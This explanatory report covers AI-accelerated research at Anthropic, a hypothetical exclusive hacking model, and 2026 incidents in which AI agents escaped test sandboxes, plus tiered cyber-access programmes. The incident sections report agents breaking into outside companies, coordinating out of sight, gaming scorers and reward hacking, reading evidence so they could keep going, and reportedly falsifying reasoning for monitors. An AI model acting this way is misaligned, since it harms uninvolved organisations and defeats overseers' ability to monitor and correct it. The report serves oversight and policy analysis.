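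The 26% measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes or how important it is. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the old time, or go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because supervising takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the rest. The share also depends on what one counts. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, though people still directed most of the research.

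Anthropic produced the estimate by using AI to rate its own records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. The rise since February is steep enough that moderate rating errors would not erase it, but the exact number deserves little weight.

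The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The tests may exaggerate the gain because they favour tasks that are easy to check.

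Researchers had disagreed beforehand about how much AI would have to help staff in order to double the pace. Anthropic had estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times what it was seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took this to mean about 40-fold and guessed that 5-fold would be enough. By October, staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive. METR considers such answers very weak evidence, but people probably overstate their own gains, which would put the true gain even further below 40, so Redwood's guess looks closer.

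A faster pace has a limited effect on a lead if rivals speed up too. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, *T* months later. If the leader is moving at *s* times the old pace, the gap between their models is roughly

gap = *s* × *T* months of progress at the old pace.

A four-month lead is worth four months of progress at the old pace. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same lead is worth eight months of progress at the old pace, and if it becomes fifty times as fast, 200 months, or nearly 17 years. A four-month lead might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage at fifty times the old pace, but almost certainly not at twice the old pace.

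To lengthen its calendar lead as well, the leader would have to speed up more than its rivals, perhaps because it has more computing power or keeps its best research model to itself. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Its staff were already using internal models in their research. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within a year, but its view of them had changed several times during the study and it was not confident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

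Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic's public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the omissions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the details lets the company that gains from the speed-up decide what the public learns about it.

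### Six months with an exclusive hacking model

Imagine a company whose unreleased model is somewhat better than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody matches it for six months, and a handful of executives decide to use it for the company's benefit.

In the first weeks, the holder could collect software vulnerabilities without reporting them to the software's makers. The collection would lose value as other people found and fixed the same flaws, so the holder would have a reason to use it soon.

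Stealing information would probably be most useful, because the victims might never notice. The executives could learn what regulators were planning, what a journalist had found out, or how low a supplier would go in a negotiation. Rivals' research would be especially valuable, since it could lengthen the lead. The executives might later blackmail people, disrupt a competitor's business, or offer a government secret help in return for favourable treatment. Each of these three steps involves someone outside the group or causes visible damage, which makes discovery more likely.

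After six months the company would still have no police, courts or soldiers. Breaking into a ministry's computers does not make its officials obey, and officials who discover the intrusion can disconnect the machines and fall back on slower methods. Nobody was monitoring UK AISI's test networks, so the model might also fail against well-defended targets. The company could seriously damage competitors and democratic oversight, but it could not govern a country. When rivals caught up, it would lose its technical advantage but keep the stolen information and any undetected access.

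An intelligence agency acting through the company would be in a stronger position than the executives. It already has trained staff and, in many cases, legal permission to spy abroad. It could use the stolen information at once, and the state behind it has the police and soldiers that the executives lacked.

Several groups might notice, though each could also miss it:

| Who might notice | What they could see | Why they might miss it |
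|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | Logs and unexplained use of computing power | Executives can limit a project to a few people |
| Cloud providers | How much computing power the company uses | Heavy use looks like ordinary research |
| Victims and security firms | Break-ins, or the same rare flaw in several places | They may suspect a foreign state |
| Intelligence agencies | Patterns across many victims | They may not know that the model exists |
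| Outside evaluators | The model's abilities and perhaps its internal use | The company decides what they can see |

Staff would be in the best position to notice misuse of an exclusive model. Anthropic runs about 30,000 AI agents at a time on its most-used internal platform and automatically checks every action before it happens. In August its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. A slower system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. A company could catch a great deal this way, but the monitors are mainly meant to catch agents that misbehave. An agent that faithfully carries out an executive's improper order might look normal, and an executive with enough authority could exempt a project from monitoring.

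### What stands in the way

Six months is a generous assumption, since rivals matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview on individual hacking tests within one to four months. The executives in the scenario would have to start without knowing how long their lead would last. Short leads are therefore a strong objection to plans that depend on exclusive access, at least while progress is no faster than it is now. They are a weaker objection to plans that use secret loyalties, because if a company hid a loyalty in a model that governments then adopted widely, it could keep working long after rivals caught up.

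Most developers also depend on other companies for chips and data centres. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which could cut it off within hours if it openly tried to seize power. But a supplier can't act on what it doesn't know about, and in the scenario it would see only that the developer was using a lot of computing power. A supplier that has invested in the developer may also hesitate to act because it has a lot to lose from a scandal. Dependence on suppliers is a weaker check on Google's own models, because Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

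Employees are a better safeguard for now. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", his departure added to public anxiety about AI within days. An employee with proof of a plot could have a far greater effect. Companies still need such people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. Davidson and colleagues would reply that automation removes this protection. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. It is risky to extrapolate from a curve that only began rising in February,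 but even a much slower trend would leave fewer people in a position to refuse to take part.

Some plots might never have needed many people. Two researchers, Lamerton and Roger, gave a model a working secret loyalty with ordinary training methods. Doing the same at a frontier developer would be harder, since colleagues review the data and test the results, but a chief executive would still need far fewer accomplices than the Moscow plotters did.

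Only a state can stop a company by searching its offices, arresting its executives or taking over its data centres, and no AI company in 2026 could resist by force. But officials have to know about the danger and want to act on it. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for regulation and a slower pace, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules.

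The state's power does not protect against misuse of the model by its own leaders. A government strong enough to stop a company's executives from misusing a model can also order them to hand over a version that doesn't refuse requests, or to train one that obeys the president personally. The company would then be one of the checks on the government, and its engineers and lawyers would have to decide whether to comply.

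## How the holder could lose control of the model

A company can lose control of a model without anyone inside it meaning harm. Outsiders may gain access to the model, thieves may copy its weights, or the model may do damage on its own while staff are using or testing it. Any of these can happen even if the company has never released the model to the public.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

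On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few members of a private Discord group started using it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) retells Bloomberg's account of how they got in. One member was a contractor for Anthropic and already had some access. The group guessed where Anthropic kept the new model with the help of information about the company's practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

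The group was still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group's members had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg based its story on documents and one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* adds that the company had no evidence of a problem beyond those systems. There is no known harm, but the evidence that none occurred is fairly thin.

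David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable, because about 40 companies had the model and thousands of their employees could probably reach it. If, for example, 2,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. Lindner also assumed that China had already got in, but gave no evidence. In this case outsiders got in through Anthropic's own contractor, so a shorter list of partner companies might not have kept them out.

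### Stealing the weights

Anthropic can cut off unauthorised users once it finds them, but a thief with the weights has the model for good.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, sets out a widely used scale for this risk. It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it would probably stop | RAND's rough picture of that attacker |
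|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

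RAND concluded that no company could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years and help from national security agencies.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups. It did not claim they would stop its own most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company, so it was claiming roughly level 3 security. Google's framework of February 2025 recommended level 2 for models that greatly help with cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Those recommendations were for future models and show little about how strong Google's defences were.

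By April 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company prioritised stronger defences over other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

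Restricting outgoing traffic helps protect model weights because the files are large. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second, and about two weeks at a tenth of that speed, which gives a security team time to notice. Anthropic did not say which class of attacker its defences would now stop, so outsiders cannot rate those defences on RAND's scale.

Withholding a model from the public does little to protect its weights from theft, because the company still has to store them. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release may even make it a target for thieves.

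### The Hugging Face break-in

Testers measure how well a model can hack by turning off the filters that apply to customers and giving the model exercises in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. The company says it never intended to release this model, and that it deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI had launched many copies of its models as separate agents, each with its own exercise. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating,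 and stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in a software service that all the sandboxes shared. They used the service to reach the internet and leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercises were scored. Many kept trying for days to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

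The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Over the following week, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams had seen message-board activity and unauthorised internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the security team repaired it without realising what the messages meant. The tests then resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

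OpenAI's customers were better protected from these models than its own research systems were. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also said that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident.

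The outside investigation covered only part of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to analyse only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the training in which the behaviour first appeared and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators said they had noted anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions.

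Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier, OpenAI had described another escape, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company paused the model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

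The outside testing firm Irregular had built exercises in which these models were supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of anything to get online.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

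Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from the company to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

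When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to make the model behave as intended. It had largely taken the models' written reasoning at face value, and in it the models often described the internet as simulated.

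In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly.

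The internal research model decided to stop its attack, but it continued in most reruns, so the decision was less reassuring than it first seemed. Anthropic found no attempt in any of the four cases to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models said they were in a simulation, which may partly explain why they behaved differently.

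Anthropic was judging its own models, but its second assessment is more believable because it was less favourable to the company than the first. METR agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. Those terms are broader than the ones OpenAI set for its outside investigators.

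### Meta, Google and the British testers

Meta confirmed its own case in early August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reports that Irregular accidentally gave one of Meta's models internet access and that the model then exploited a security flaw. Meta promised a full account after its investigation. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta's and Anthropic's models got out because of configuration errors, while OpenAI's found their own way out.

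Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, in another exercise run by Irregular. Again, one of the companies shared a name with a fictional target. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Google therefore compared the case to a bug bounty, in which companies reward people for reporting flaws in their systems. The comparison is poor because companies that run bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not. Google also declined to say which version of Gemini was involved, which makes its claim that the model "acted appropriately" hard to check.

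| Developer | How the models reached the internet | When the developer knew | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploited unknown flaws | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Connection left open by mistake | 24 July, and August for the fourth case | 30 July and September |
| Meta | Connection left open by mistake | Late July | Early August |
| Google | Connection left open by mistake | Late July | 18 September |

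Irregular confirmed that the breaches in its tests of Anthropic, Meta and Google models were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The three cases are therefore not independent evidence of carelessness by three companies, but each developer had relied on this one supplier to keep its models contained. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been monitoring such tests in real time.

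Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in late July, although it had given the models internet access deliberately. AISI reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was among the models involved. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reports that the attempts failed and that the institute knew of no real harm.

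### Why internal use is risky

Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, had warned about models inside companies a year earlier, when few laws covered internal use. Its *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, argues that a company's own staff get the most capable models first, and may use them with fewer safeguards and with access to code and computing power that no customer has. If such a model pursued goals of its own while helping with AI research, it could influence later models, and people might not notice until the problem had spread through several generations.

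Apollo compares AI with other dangerous industries. Rules on handling pathogens, for instance, apply inside the laboratory, long before any product reaches a customer. Apollo wants developers to decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, test the model for deception, keep monitoring it, and share information about it with selected government bodies.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents inside the four companies it studied could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that within months, agents would find it substantially easier to make one hard to shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept an unauthorised project going for days.

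METR's conclusions may be somewhat favorable to the companies. Any of them could have left the exercise without the public knowing, and they could remove non-public information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment.

Anthropic tried to deal with such risks by reviewing Mythos Preview for 24 hours before internal use. A day is long enough to run many short tests in parallel. But each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a one-day review could easily miss behaviour that appears only late in a long task. Even the company's longer pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

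Such a review also comes too late for problems that arise in training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to get rewards without doing its tasks properly. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another during a training run in May, about two months before the break-in.

### Staff who doubt that models can be released

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that by November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The Axios article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or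 wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and others were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. As an example, the spokesperson said the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to allow for more security work.

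The account rests on unnamed sources, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or a few thousand. Readers can't tell which models the sources had seen or how the tests worked. The claim that internal models are hard to contain is still credible, because OpenAI has published its own evidence. The claim that models deceive their monitors needs more support. In the Hugging Face case, agents researched ways to falsify records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

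### Whether withholding lowers the total risk

Keeping a model from the public prevents millions of strangers from misusing it, a benefit that is easy to underrate because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. The benefit was probably large for Mythos Preview, because it could build working exploits when few other models could, and the only outsiders known to have used it without permission apparently did not attack anyone.

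The known damage from unreleased models in 2026 happened during internal tests. These incidents suggest that withholding a model leaves much of the remaining risk inside the company, where fewer people can see it. A model kept for internal use can still attack other companies, and its weights are still worth stealing. If staff use it for research for a year without releasing it, they may also give it more access to the company's systems than any customer would. The incidents are not an argument for earlier release, since a developer has to test a model before it can release it safely.

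Whether the total risk falls therefore depends on how well the company protects itself and others from its own model. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably detected behaviour like that in the incidents. Separate new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

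## Giving access only to approved users

Restricted access is meant to let defenders use a dangerous model while keeping it from criminals. It works only if the developer approves the right users and notices when one of them misuses the model.

### Project Glasswing

According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar models. It wanted the makers of important software to use the time before then to secure their software. It also lacked filters good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a weaker model first.

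Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch on 7 April 2026. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Some of the launch partners already had close ties to Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply it with computing power, and they and Microsoft offer its models through their cloud services. But all three also make or run some of the world's most widely used software, so an impartial judge might well have picked them too.

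Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, which would be $2 million each if 50 organisations shared them equally. After the credits were used up, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, $2 million would buy 16 billion output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it set the price. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, of which $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security groups and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

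On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the partners' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

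Besides limiting the partners to cybersecurity work, Anthropic monitored them with probes, which are small programs that read signals inside the model. The probes detected three kinds of work: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; work that could cause great harm but that defenders also do, such as building exploits; and ordinary security work, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it would not block partners' requests that triggered a probe. In public models, it planned to block worm-writing completely and exploit-building in most cases. Glasswing's protection therefore came almost entirely from choosing the partners well.

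### From application to withdrawal

The April announcement did not specify what an organisation had to do to become a partner. Anthropic's current rules are much more explicit. On 6 October the company expanded an existing scheme for security professionals and said that Glasswing's members would move into the scheme's top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the process, which starts with the choice of a tier.

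| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 |

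Anthropic then checks who the applicant is. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove that they do this kind of work. A small testing firm without better-known credentials, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

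Applicants for the two upper tiers must attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, do the work on devices they control and run background checks. These conditions address the sort of weakness that let outsiders reach Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day it was announced, though an attestation doesn't prove that the applicant meets them.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and the clients may not instruct the model themselves. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. It relaxes only its cyber safeguards, and only as far as the tier requires. Its filters on biology stay in place for everyone.

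Members must normally let Anthropic store their requests and the model's answers so it can look for misuse. Companies have good reason to dislike this, because the records may describe flaws they have not yet fixed. Anthropic exempts some organisations, but it then has less evidence if one of their employees misuses the model.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that goes over its user limit can lose access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. A refused applicant may apply again after seven days, but the published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company.

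User limits reduce the risk of a leak at each organisation more than they reduce the total risk. Suppose, as before, that each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a given year. At one organisation with 25 users, the chance of a leak that year is about 2.5%. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members had 25 users, there would be about 5,000 users, and the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. Monitoring users and quickly withdrawing access therefore matter even when the vetting is good.

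Even an independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for the lowest tier, which includes the current Mythos models. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations had access to any Mythos model.

Anthropic can also share some of the benefit without giving users the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which a business customer selects some of its own code and Mythos 5 searches it for flaws. The customer receives a list of findings with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This is safer than direct access, although a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker. It still matters who the customers are, because anyone can copy an open-source program and present it as their own code.

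### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Glasswing. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it also promised $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws. One week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks that it could automate, and did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did not mention Anthropic, but the remark closely fits Glasswing.

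OpenAI still restricted its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it first gave to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. The company had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse programs without their source code. The main difference from Glasswing was that people could apply and knew roughly what OpenAI would check.

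OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same user differ by level of access. The user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards refused and offered defensive help instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit. It declined to try the exploit on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for doing so and tested it on a local server.

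By August many defenders were complaining that frontier models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by reorganising access under Daybreak, its suite of security products, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login:

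| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made hardly any difference in OpenAI's own test because it removed only the filters outside the model and left the trained refusals in place. Red, by contrast, came with a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. The test focused on the riskiest requests, so it does not show how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

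OpenAI has since tightened the rules as its models have improved. In August it described Red as available to approved individuals as well as organisations, but it now takes applications only from organisations. An organisation with Red needs further approval to use the strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. Blue alone no longer loosens the safeguards on the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgment, unlike the automated identity checks it promised in April.

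CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called OpenAI's programme more open than Anthropic's but still carefully gated. That was fair when Anthropic chose its own partners, but since October both companies have accepted applications from individuals for basic defensive work and reserved the most permissive access for organisations. OpenAI has promised more money than Anthropic. Its Daybreak page lists $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure and others.

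OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model that helps life science researchers with work such as designing experiments and analysing genes and proteins. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have staff and rules to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI admitted only US business customers in April, then opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for laboratories at American universities. Organisations that need less can apply for a lower tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, to use OpenAI's general models for biological work.

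| Programme | Who can get in | What the company considers |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | Organisations that Anthropic selected | How much depends on their software |
| Cyber Verification Program, October | Individuals in the lowest tier, organisations in all | Identity, security work, protective measures |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, April | Individuals and teams | Identity, with more vetting for GPT-5.4-Cyber |
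| Daybreak, current rules | Individuals in Blue, organisations in both tiers | Identity, intended use, risk, benefit to others |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and university laboratories | Public benefit, oversight, security |

An independent security researcher can therefore get some form of trusted access from both companies, but an independent biologist cannot get GPT-Rosalind. The stricter rule for biology makes sense if early access is mainly meant to let people repair weaknesses before attackers find them, because a software maker can often fix a flaw within days or weeks, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer. However, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on only 6 of the 11 research tasks in one set, so in April the restricted model was not far ahead of what the public already had.

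### The rule behind the tiers

All these programmes follow the same general rule: the more dangerous a capability is, the fewer people should have it and the more conditions they should meet. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, turn the rule into a procedure. They rate an AI system by its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Each rating points to a tier, from 1 (open to nearly everyone) to 3 (vetted organisations only, with full records of use). The system goes into the highest tier that any rating indicates:

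tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety).

A program for teaching schoolchildren would be in tier 1 by purpose, but its autonomy would push it towards tier 3 if it could also work for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. A developer could not lower the tier by calling the program educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers, because otherwise nobody would check developers' ratings of their own systems.

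One model can be in several tiers at once. Anthropic describes the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as the same model with different safeguards. The company therefore has to sort requests as well as models, which is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often make the same request.

For example, a bank may need a working exploit to test whether a repair has worked, and a thief needs the same exploit to rob the bank. If 1,000 people request it in the same words and one of them is the thief, a filter that checks only the wording must either allow every request or block them all. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies, although the request did not mention whose computer it was. Those cookies can let a thief into someone's accounts.

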